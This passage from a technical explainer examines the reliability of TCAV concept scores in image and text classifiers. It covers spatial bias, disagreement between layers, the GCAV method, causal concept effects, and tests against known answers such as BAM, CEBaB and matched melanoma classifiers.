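Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosines between the CAVs of related concepts and checking that they match expectations. For example, regular and irregular streaks on a skin lesion should not have similar CAVs. The cosines also depend on the shared counterexamples, so an unexpected value is a reason to look at the pictures before drawing conclusions about the network.

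### Where the concept appears in the picture

At most layers of a convolutional network, a CAV has separate numbers for each position in the picture. If the concept pictures mostly show stripes on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left".

Suppose a layer has one stripe detector for the left half of the picture and one for the right, and a class logit has the gradient (2, −1) with respect to them. Pictures with stripes on the left give a CAV of (1, 0) and a sensitivity of 2. Pictures with stripes on the right give a CAV of (0, 1) and a sensitivity of −1. Pictures with stripes everywhere give a CAV of (1, 1) and a sensitivity of 1. A researcher could reasonably label all three concept sets "striped".

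Nicolson and colleagues built classes of this kind in Elements, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "striped" and "striped left" had high scores, while the score for "striped right" often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs. They found a similar but smaller effect in a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't rely on convolution.

To detect the problem, they recommend plotting the CAV's "spatial norms", the length of the part of the CAV at each position. If the map is uneven, some parts of the picture contribute more to the sensitivity than others. The maps need averaging over several runs, because each CAV has its own random pattern even when the concept pictures have no preferred position.

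In the melanoma experiment, these maps exposed a problem with "dark borders", one of three possible confounders that the researchers labelled by hand, along with dark corners and rulers. At early layers, the CAV for dark borders was strong only at the top of the picture. The researchers retrained all three CAVs on randomly flipped pictures, which raised their accuracy and made the scores significant at more layers. But the map for dark borders hardly changed, which suggests that the network itself encodes borders unevenly.

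### Altered concept pictures

Tampering with the concept pictures can also make the score misleading. Brown and Kvinge showed that subtle changes to these pictures can make a relevant concept look unimportant or an irrelevant one look important, without any change to the network. In one test, they made corgis appear to matter for recognising honeycombs. Pictures altered for one network also had some effect on the results for others. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on dotted pictures and raised the TCAV score of "dotted" for "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet from 0.52 to 0.96.

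Held-out accuracy may not reveal that someone has tampered with the concept set. If all the pictures were altered in the same way, the held-out ones contain the same changes, and the classifier can still sort them correctly. An analyst who didn't collect the pictures herself can repeat the test with an independent set.

### Why layers disagree

A concept can have different scores at different layers even if every CAV is accurate, partly because layers represent different aspects of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that match the CAV for "car" at successive layers of a ResNet-50. The images contained box-like shapes at early layers and whole sections of cars at later ones.

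The calculation itself can also make layers disagree. Moving an early layer's activation along its CAV *u* moves a later layer's activation in a direction that usually depends on the image. By the chain rule, the early layer's sensitivity equals the dot product of the later layer's gradient and that direction. The later layer's own CAV is the same for every image, so it can't match a direction that varies between images.

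ReLU, the most common non-linear step in image classifiers, replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose there is one striped picture and one counterexample, and the zebra logit equals the first of two ReLU outputs minus twice the second. The first output is positive in every image.

| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Striped picture | (3, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |
| Counterexample | (1, −1.5) | (1, 0) |
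| CAV | (2, 2) | (2, 0.5) |
| Sensitivity of zebra images whose second number is negative before the ReLU | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of zebra images whose second number is positive before the ReLU | −2 | 1 |

If the second number is positive in four of ten zebra images, the score is 0.6 before the ReLU and 1 after it. Both scores are correct. Before the ReLU, most of the difference in the second number lies below zero, where it doesn't affect the logit. Only the CAV from before the ReLU includes that part.

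Nicolson and colleagues prove that CAVs in two different layers can have the same effect for every input only if the steps between the layers are linear, apart from a possible component that repeats exactly along the first CAV. Steps such as the ReLU don't meet this condition. In a test with stripes and ResNet-50, even the best later-layer match they could find for an earlier CAV wasn't exact. The later layer's ordinary CAV was a worse match, though better than CAVs from random pictures. But TCAV scores can agree even when the CAVs don't, because the proof concerns the full effect on the activations, while TCAV uses only the sign of the effect on one logit.

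A concept's scores at different layers often agree, but not always. In Elements, the score for "cross" for the class "solid red squares" was high at one layer and low at the next. The classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both layers, so their accuracy didn't reveal the inconsistency. The low score is more plausible because a cross can't be a square. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to count towards "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no clear effect at earlier ones, although accuracies were above 96% throughout.

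### Two measures of agreement

Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement by counting how many layers have a score above that of random CAVs. Their consistency score is

|2 × (share of layers above − 0.5)|

The measure is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. It is meant for significant scores, so a concept that is significant at only one layer gets a 1.

The ResNet-50 test covered 96 combinations of class and concept across eight layers. Consistency averaged 0.868, compared with about 0.27 if each layer's side were decided by coin toss. Still, 13 of the 96 combinations scored below 0.5. In the simple version of Elements, consistency averaged 0.841, and 158 of 690 combinations scored below 0.5.

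*E-TCAV* measures agreement differently, as one minus the mean absolute difference between two layers' scores. The idea is to choose a threshold and count a concept as present at a layer if its score is above it. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the two layers give different results for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, which is 30% of the range, so their agreement is 0.7. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The table assumes that random CAVs average 0.5 and that all scores are significant.

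| Scores at two layers | Agreement in *E-TCAV* | Consistency in Nicolson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.00 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |

*E-TCAV* compares each layer's scores with those of the penultimate layer, where a run can score only 0 or 1. If those 0s and 1s are equally frequent, a layer whose scores are unrelated to them has an average agreement of 0.5. *E-TCAV* highlights agreement values above 0.75 and recommends the penultimate layer as a substitute for the last five layers.

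With difference-of-means CAVs, 45 of the 60 results for image classifiers are above 0.75, compared with 35 of 60 for support vector machines. Eight of those 45 come from the last blocks of Inception and ResNet, where the algebra of averaging all but guarantees near-perfect agreement. Without these eight, 37 of 52 are above 0.75. In the toxic-comment test, the difference of means gave perfect agreement at all five layers of RoBERTa, while support vector machines gave 0.44 to 0.70.

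The exceptions are large. The table shows some of the lowest results for the difference of means.

| Network and layer | Dataset | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, denselayer16 | Faces | 0.200 |
| Inception v3, Mixed_6e | Artificial shapes | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50, layer3.4 | Everyday photos | 0.244 |
| DenseNet-121, denselayer13 | Faces | 0.529 |
| DenseNet-121, denselayer15 | Skin lesions | 0.548 |

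The first three are well below 0.5, so the two layers often gave opposite answers. Distance from the output doesn't explain the DenseNet results on faces, because denselayer15 reaches 0.999 there even though denselayer16 is closer to the output.

The design of DenseNet may be the reason. Each dense layer adds 32 channels to those from earlier layers and passes all of them on, so the last layer contributes only 32 of the 1,024 channels that reach the pooling layer. A CAV computed from that layer's output alone would show how the logit responds to the concept through those 32 channels. The other 992 could have the opposite effect on the logit.

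### Making the layers agree

He and colleagues regard disagreement between layers as a fault to remove. Their method, GCAV, builds one global CAV for each concept in three stages:

1. A separate small network for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length, such as 4,096 numbers. A matching decoder can turn the compressed version back into a CAV.
2. A further network brings the compressed CAVs for the same concept closer together across layers and pushes them away from random CAVs.
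3. A fusion network combines them into a single global vector, and the decoders translate this vector back into a CAV for each layer.

The fusion network learns by minimising both the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and a consistency loss, which grows as the new CAVs move away from the layers' own CAVs. The main experiments give the variance three times the weight of the consistency loss.

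These are some of the results for "zebra", with the original TCAV first and GCAV second.

| Network | Concept | Mean score across layers | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463 / 0.373 | 0.218 / 0.019 |
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783 / 0.699 | 0.185 / 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 / 0.503 | 0.232 / 0.027 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484 / 0.408 | 0.130 / 0.021 |
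| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 / 0.600 | 0.145 / 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 / 0.628 | 0.095 / 0.031 |

GCAV scores vary much less than TCAV scores, but this isn't evidence that they are more accurate, because GCAV was trained to reduce that variation. In MobileNetV2, zigzags score slightly higher than stripes with both methods. If that ranking is wrong, GCAV has made the error look more certain without correcting it.

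He and colleagues also count it as an improvement that "dotted", which they consider irrelevant to zebras, scores lower. But a network may well respond to something that dots and stripes share, such as strong contrast, and a high score for dots against random photos would then be correct. The researchers also report that their maps of where a concept appears in an image cover the zebra's body more closely, and that altered concept pictures affect the score less. The altered pictures that raised the original score for "dotted" from 0.52 to 0.96 raised the GCAV score from 0.38 to 0.49. Resistance to tampering is useful, but a score that responds less to its concept pictures may also respond less to real differences between concepts.

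The scores also depend on how the two losses are weighted. With equal weights, the mean score for stripes in GoogLeNet was 0.841 and the standard deviation was 0.172, close to the original 0.185. Giving the variance loss three times the weight reduced the standard deviation to 0.042 but lowered the mean to 0.699. Without the consistency loss, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, so the layers agreed but the scores gave no information about the concept.

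Whether making the layers' scores agree removes error depends on why they disagreed. If each layer's scores vary widely from run to run, much of the gap between layers may be noise, which the analyst can reduce without forcing the layers to agree. If each layer's score is steady, as in DenseNet on faces, the gap may come from a CAV that mixes in another concept, or from a real difference in how the layers affect the prediction. A single global score would hide both, so the analyst should report the layers separately and examine the CAVs where the scores disagree.

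## Tests against known answers and causal effects

Scores that agree across runs and layers can all be wrong in the same way. To check them, researchers need to know how much a network depends on a concept before they run TCAV. They can train a network so that its dependence on the concept is known, or add the concept to real inputs and see how the output changes.

### A tiny step and a whole concept

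The TCAV score describes how the logit responds to a tiny step along the CAV. Adding stripes to a picture usually moves the activation much further, and the logit may change direction on the way. Suppose a layer has one number, a, for how striped a picture is, and the CAV points towards larger values of a. If the class logit is a(2 − a), its slope is 2 − 2a, so an image at a = 0.5 has a sensitivity of 1, but the logit falls once a passes 1.

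| Step | New value of a | Logit | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.76 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.25 | −2 |

If adding stripes moves the activation by 2, the logit falls by 2. TCAV still counts the image as positive, and a class of such images scores 1.

A score can also be too low, because TCAV measures the slope at images that often show the concept already. Suppose the zebra logit is 3a up to a = 1 and stays at 3 after that, where a is the strength of the stripes concept. Zebra pictures at a = 2 have a slope of zero, so stripes score 0, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit from 3 to 0.

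Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure of the whole change. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output (usually a probability), and E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image without changing anything else.

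Adding a concept to images is different from selecting images that already have it. Suppose a network outputs 1 for every picture with a bicycle and 0 for every other picture. If 90% of the pictures with cars also show a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without cars, the average output is 0.9 with cars and 0.1 without, a difference of 0.8. But editing the cars out of the pictures wouldn't change any output, so the causal concept effect of cars is 0.

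The effect depends on how one adds the concept, since pasting a cut-out car into a street photo differs from photographing a street with a car in it. The definition also assumes that one can change the concept alone, which isn't possible for concepts that exclude each other. Because the output is a probability, the effect can be small for a confident network even when the logit changes a lot. In a two-class network, lowering the logit from 7 to 5 changes the probability from 0.999 to 0.993, while lowering it from 1 to −1 changes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27.

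### Captions and pasted dogs

Kim and colleagues included a known-answer test in the original TCAV paper. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. When none of the captions were wrong, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab", so a network could learn to rely on the caption instead of the rest of the picture.

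The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant that the network had learned to use the picture. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the image concept were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the share of wrong captions increased.

This accuracy is only a rough guide to the size of an effect. Suppose the picture adds 3 to the cab logit, the caption adds 5, and the other logits are 0. Removing the caption lowers the cab logit from 8 to 3, but the network still predicts "cab". Accuracy doesn't fall, which suggests the picture matters more, although the caption has the larger effect. The image concept was also easy, because its examples were pictures of the class itself. In De Santis and colleagues' similar experiment with stamped letters, TCAV gave high scores to both letters and objects.

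Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test called BAM. They pasted objects from ten categories into photographs of ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they erased the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the second network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Objects therefore mattered far more to the first network, so its TCAV scores for objects should be higher.

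The gap between the two networks was larger for TCAV than for any of the saliency methods in the comparison. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of a picture, had the next largest gap, close to TCAV's. The size of the gap depends partly on each method's scale, because a TCAV score can jump from 0 to 1 when a slope changes sign, whereas the average brightness of a region in a saliency map usually changes less.

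For a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. The first was trained on images in which only bamboo forests had dogs pasted into them, so a dog identified the scene. For the tenth, all ten kinds of scene had dogs, so a dog no longer helped identify the scene. Of the methods compared, TCAV gave scores whose differences across the networks most closely followed the loss of accuracy after removing the dog.

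The accuracy figures, however, fall into roughly two groups. Removing the dog from images of bamboo forests lowered the accuracy of the first six networks by 14 to 21 percentage points, and changed that of the last four by at most 2. A method could therefore get a high correlation just by separating those two groups. BAM also tests only whether a concept matters more to one network than to another, so it can't show whether a score of 0.9 in a single network is too high.

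The concept pictures for TCAV were good in this test because every object appears equally often in every scene, so pictures with and without a dog differ in little besides the dog. Most concept sets are less balanced.

### High scores for small effects

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV scores with causal effects. In their simplest dataset, each picture shows one red or green bar. The network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour. The researchers could recolour a bar without changing anything else, so they could calculate the effect of colour exactly.

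They trained networks on datasets with different links between colour and orientation. They then did the same with an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers, and with blond hair in a network that labels faces as female or male. For the faces, they estimated the effect by changing hair colour with StarGAN, an image-editing network. The table shows some of their results. The "simple difference" is the average output for pictures with the concept minus the average for those without it.

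| Concept | Share with the concept in each class | Causal effect | Simple difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
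| Blond hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blond hair | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Within each group of three, the TCAV scores are in the right order, but their size indicates the size of the effect much less reliably. Scores of 0.94 to 0.96 go with effects ranging from 0.18 to 0.39, and in one case a score of 0.76 goes with an effect of zero.

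Goyal and colleagues describe three datasets of bars in which the network learned to ignore colour. TCAV scored colour at 0 when the dataset was balanced, 0.76 when the split was 60/40, and 1 when it was 90/10, although the causal effect of colour was zero in all three.

They attribute the high scores to the correlation between colour and class. The concept pictures could be responsible, as with the red triangles in Nicolson and colleagues' test. If the pictures come from the 60/40 dataset, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones, so a difference-of-means CAV for "red" also points slightly towards "horizontal". With a 90/10 split, the orientation part of the CAV is four times as large, so noise would give fewer runs the wrong sign.

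This also explains why TCAV resembles the simple difference. As shown earlier, the sensitivity is a difference between two average logits when the CAV is an unscaled difference of means and only a linear map follows the layer. If the counterexamples are ordinary pictures without the concept, that sensitivity is the simple difference measured in logits, and the TCAV score uses only its sign.

Most pictures don't come with an exact edited copy, so Goyal and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates pictures from a compressed description. They used it to generate pairs of pictures with the same description but different concept labels. For the bars, the estimates from these pairs were within 0.05 of the true effects. A second version, which started from real pictures, was less reliable. In one case it estimated an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

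### Edited restaurant reviews

For text, people can write the edited copies themselves. Crowdworkers did this for CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews from Abraham and colleagues, expanding 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts by changing what they said about the food, service, noise or ambiance. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised the rating predicted by the language model BERT by 1.90 stars on average, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.75 stars.

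The table shows how far each method's predicted changes were from the actual ones for BERT when it predicts one to five stars. A direction error of 0 means the predicted and actual changes point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles on average. The size error compares only the lengths of the two changes, and the combined error is the distance between the two changes.

| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
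|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TCAV sensitivities | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Comparison with a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| INLP, which erases the concept from the activation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

TCAV was no better than guessing at predicting the direction of an effect, and worse than guessing at predicting its size. The simple alternative in the third row finds another review with the same food, service, noise and ambiance ratings as the edited review, and uses the model's output for that review as its prediction.

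The direction result is partly due to how the comparison was set up. TCAV's input didn't include whether an edit made the food better or worse, so it would tend to predict the same change for both. If the test includes each edit in both directions, a prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other, and the average error will be close to 1 however good the CAV is. INLP doesn't have this problem, because erasing the concept moves good and bad reviews in opposite directions.

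The size result probably comes from a mismatch of units. If a method always predicted no change, its size error and combined error would be equal. TCAV's errors are 0.78 and 0.82, which suggests its predictions were very small. If all the reviews were alike and the predictions were at right angles to the actual changes, the predicted changes would have a length of about 0.04 and the actual ones about 0.82. The tanh scaling described earlier couldn't supply the missing step length.

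The results also vary with the task. The paper's text says that TCAV estimates size worse than random guessing when the model predicts one of three ratings, but its table shows TCAV doing slightly better for all four models. The test used the sensitivities of single reviews, so it doesn't show whether a class-wide score of 0.9 is accurate.

### Classifiers trained to detect one skin feature

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* reports a test closer to TCAV's usual purpose. The researchers trained classifiers to detect a single feature of skin lesions, such as visible blood vessels. They then checked whether TCAV picked out that feature from the seven on a checklist dermatologists use for melanoma.

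They had no expert feature labels for most of the photographs, so they used another network's predictions instead. For their first two test classifiers, they compared the quarter of photographs with the highest values for a feature to the quarter with the lowest. This worked badly for "blue-whitish veil", which is rare. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label but by 1.22 in the blood vessel label, so the classifier could succeed by detecting blood vessels.

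TCAV nevertheless ranked the veil first often enough to pass. The researchers call this result circular because the concept pictures were chosen using the same labels. "Veil" pictures chosen this way also tend to show more blood vessels, so a CAV built from them would suit a classifier that had learned to detect blood vessels.

They therefore built 16 better test classifiers, four for each of four features. They paired each photograph that had a high value for the target feature with one that had a low value but the same melanoma label and similar values for the other six features. In the training pairs, the high-value and low-value photographs differed as groups by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target feature and by at most 0.158 in any other.

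The main alternative to TCAV used a diffusion model with one setting for each feature. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. The researchers changed one setting from 0 to 1, kept the starting noise and the other settings fixed, and measured the change in the classifier's logit. They also tried a plain regression of the logit on estimated feature values and colour in real photographs.

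A classifier counted as a success for TCAV if, in at least six of eight settings, the target feature had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from the scores of random CAVs. The eight settings were the combinations of two layers, two ways of choosing concept pictures and two sets of lesions.

| Method | Targets recovered | Rank agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
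| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum's defaults | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Regression | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

Rank agreement is the average rank correlation between the results for two classifiers with the same architecture and different random seeds. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Some of TCAV's disagreement could come from real differences between classifiers, but the same classifiers differed much less when tested with the generated images.

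TCAV recovered the target in 11 of 12 ResNet-50 classifiers but in none of the four vision transformers. The transformer failures may be due to how the researchers applied TCAV. A standard vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each, plus one extra list from which it makes its prediction. The researchers averaged the activations over all these lists. After the last block, only the extra list can affect the logit, so the CAV would mostly describe numbers that have no effect on the prediction.

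The gap between 11 and 16 also looks larger than it is, because the four classifiers for each feature share their training pairs and so are not independent tests. If a feature counts as passed when at least three of its four classifiers succeeded, TCAV passed for three features and the generated images passed for all four.

Captum did worse mainly because its test used only the last of the two layers, where a run on ResNet-50 can score only 0 or 1. Across all the classifiers tested with Captum, 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Several features can then tie for the highest score, so the analyst learns little from ranking them. A calculation error also made Captum 0.9.0 report CAV accuracies of about 0.5 even for two perfectly separable sets. The error didn't affect the TCAV scores, but anyone who used those accuracies to screen CAVs would have discarded good ones.

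The generated images are not a perfect reference either. Turning up the pigmentation setting raised the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the measured veil by 7.2, so a classifier that responded to this setting might have been responding to the veil. The generator had also learned from the same predicted labels as the 16 classifiers. To reduce this overlap, the researchers built 12 more classifiers with labels from a second network, and the generated images recovered all 12 targets. These classifiers covered only three features, because the fourth, scar-like "regression structures", had too few matched pairs. The researchers did not run TCAV on them.

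The plain regression's perfect result suggests that the test was easy in one respect, since matching largely removes the correlations between features that usually mislead a regression. In classifiers trained on real melanoma labels, where those correlations remain, the regression and the generated images gave different results. The regression gave blood vessels the largest coefficient in all six main classifiers, but increasing the blood vessels in generated images raised the melanoma logit by only 0.29 on average, compared with 2.77 for pigmentation. Recovering every target in the matched test therefore doesn't show which method is right about a real classifier.

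### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

The melanoma study also tested how large a TCAV result can be when the classifier hasn't learned what melanoma looks like. The researchers shuffled the melanoma labels among the photographs, which made it impossible to learn this from them, and trained a permuted-label classifier in the same way as a real one.

The comparison used, for each classifier, the feature whose average TCAV score was furthest from the average score of the random CAVs. In the permuted-label classifier, this distance was 0.83 times the median for seven real melanoma classifiers. For example, if the median distance were 0.60 in the real classifiers, it would be about 0.50 in the permuted-label classifier, which had learned nothing about melanoma. The ratio was 0.65 at the middle layers and 0.90 at the last layers.

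This is unsurprising because, under the formula, TCAV scores don't depend on the scale of a classifier's logits. The permuted-label classifier's logits hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on real photographs, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real classifiers.

For the generated images, the same ratio was 0.023, but it was 0.47 after the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits. The unscaled ratio seems far better because the permuted-label classifier barely responded to anything, while the scaled ratio shows that pigmentation and the other settings still accounted for a fair part of the little response it had. The researchers therefore decline to rank the methods on this result.

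One such classifier is also too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers later trained 17 more, whose logits had standard deviations ranging from 0.05 to 1.97. They tested all 18 with the generated images but ran TCAV only on the first, so the typical ratio for TCAV could be higher or lower than 0.83.

Results for the 18 classifiers showed weaknesses in the test with generated images. In 13% of the combinations of classifier, feature and starting point, the result was positive and significant. The rule used for the 16 matched classifiers would have classed four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors, because some feature always ranks first, even if all the effects are tiny.

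A standardised margin worked better. It is

(target effect − largest other effect) ÷ standard deviation of the classifier's logits

For blood vessels, this margin was larger in each of the eight matched classifiers, counting both sets of labels, than in any permuted-label classifier. The same was true of all eight for pigment network, a net-like pattern of brown lines, and of seven of eight for pigmentation. For regression structures, the margins were close to zero. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

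An analyst could also use classifiers trained on permuted labels as a baseline for TCAV. This would involve training R of them, computing the same concept's score in each, and counting the number k of scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real classifier's score. The p-value is then (1 + k)/(R + 1). The smallest possible p-value with 18 classifiers is about 0.053, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19. Unlike a comparison with random CAVs, this baseline tests whether the result depends on the classifier's training labels.

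When only a linear map follows the layer, a score of 1 would hardly ever stand out against this baseline, and the baseline from untrained networks has the same weakness. Comparing the sensitivity divided by the spread of the logits would be more informative in that case.

### The reply that TCAV measures sensitivity

A defender of TCAV can reply that these tests check for something the method was never claimed to measure. The formula is a directional derivative, and Kim and colleagues call the result "conceptual sensitivity". A slope at one point is legitimate to measure, even though it need not equal the effect of adding a whole concept.

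This defends the formula well, but it is a weaker defence of how people use it. The original paper's abstract refers to how sensitive a prediction is "to the presence of stripes", and the paper describes TCAV as a global perturbation method. Its validation removed captions from pictures and checked the effect on accuracy, which tests a complete change rather than an infinitesimal one. Been Kim, the paper's first author, also co-wrote both BAM and the paper on the causal concept effect, so one of TCAV's creators helped raise the causal question.

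The reply also explains only some of the results. It accounts for a score of 0.95 alongside an effect of 0.18, because the score counts signs, not sizes, and for the shuffled-label results, because even a useless classifier has slopes. But it doesn't easily explain the score of 0.76 for colour in a network that ignores colour. If changing red to green leaves the logit the same, the average slope along the way must be zero. Individual slopes could still be positive if the logit rose and then fell, but it is more likely that the CAV partly represents orientation or that the effect on the logit is too small to show in the probabilities. The reply also doesn't easily explain the failures on the matched skin classifiers, because TCAV only had to rank seven features, and a classifier trained to detect one of them should be especially sensitive to it.

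The sensitivity equals the causal concept effect, measured in logits, if the analyst has matched pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, uses an unscaled difference-of-means CAV, and chooses a layer followed only by a linear map. Both are then the average change in the logit when the concept is added to those pictures. The analyst could get the same number without a CAV by running both pictures of each pair through the network and averaging the differences in their logits.

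At earlier layers, she can replace the tiny step with a full one. She adds the average difference between the paired activations to each image's activation, runs the remaining layers and records the change in the logit. In the first example of this section, that would give −2, whereas the slope gives +1. This is still an approximation, because adding the concept to a particular image may move its activation in a different direction from the average. For images that have an edited copy, she can compare the approximation with the actual change in the logit.
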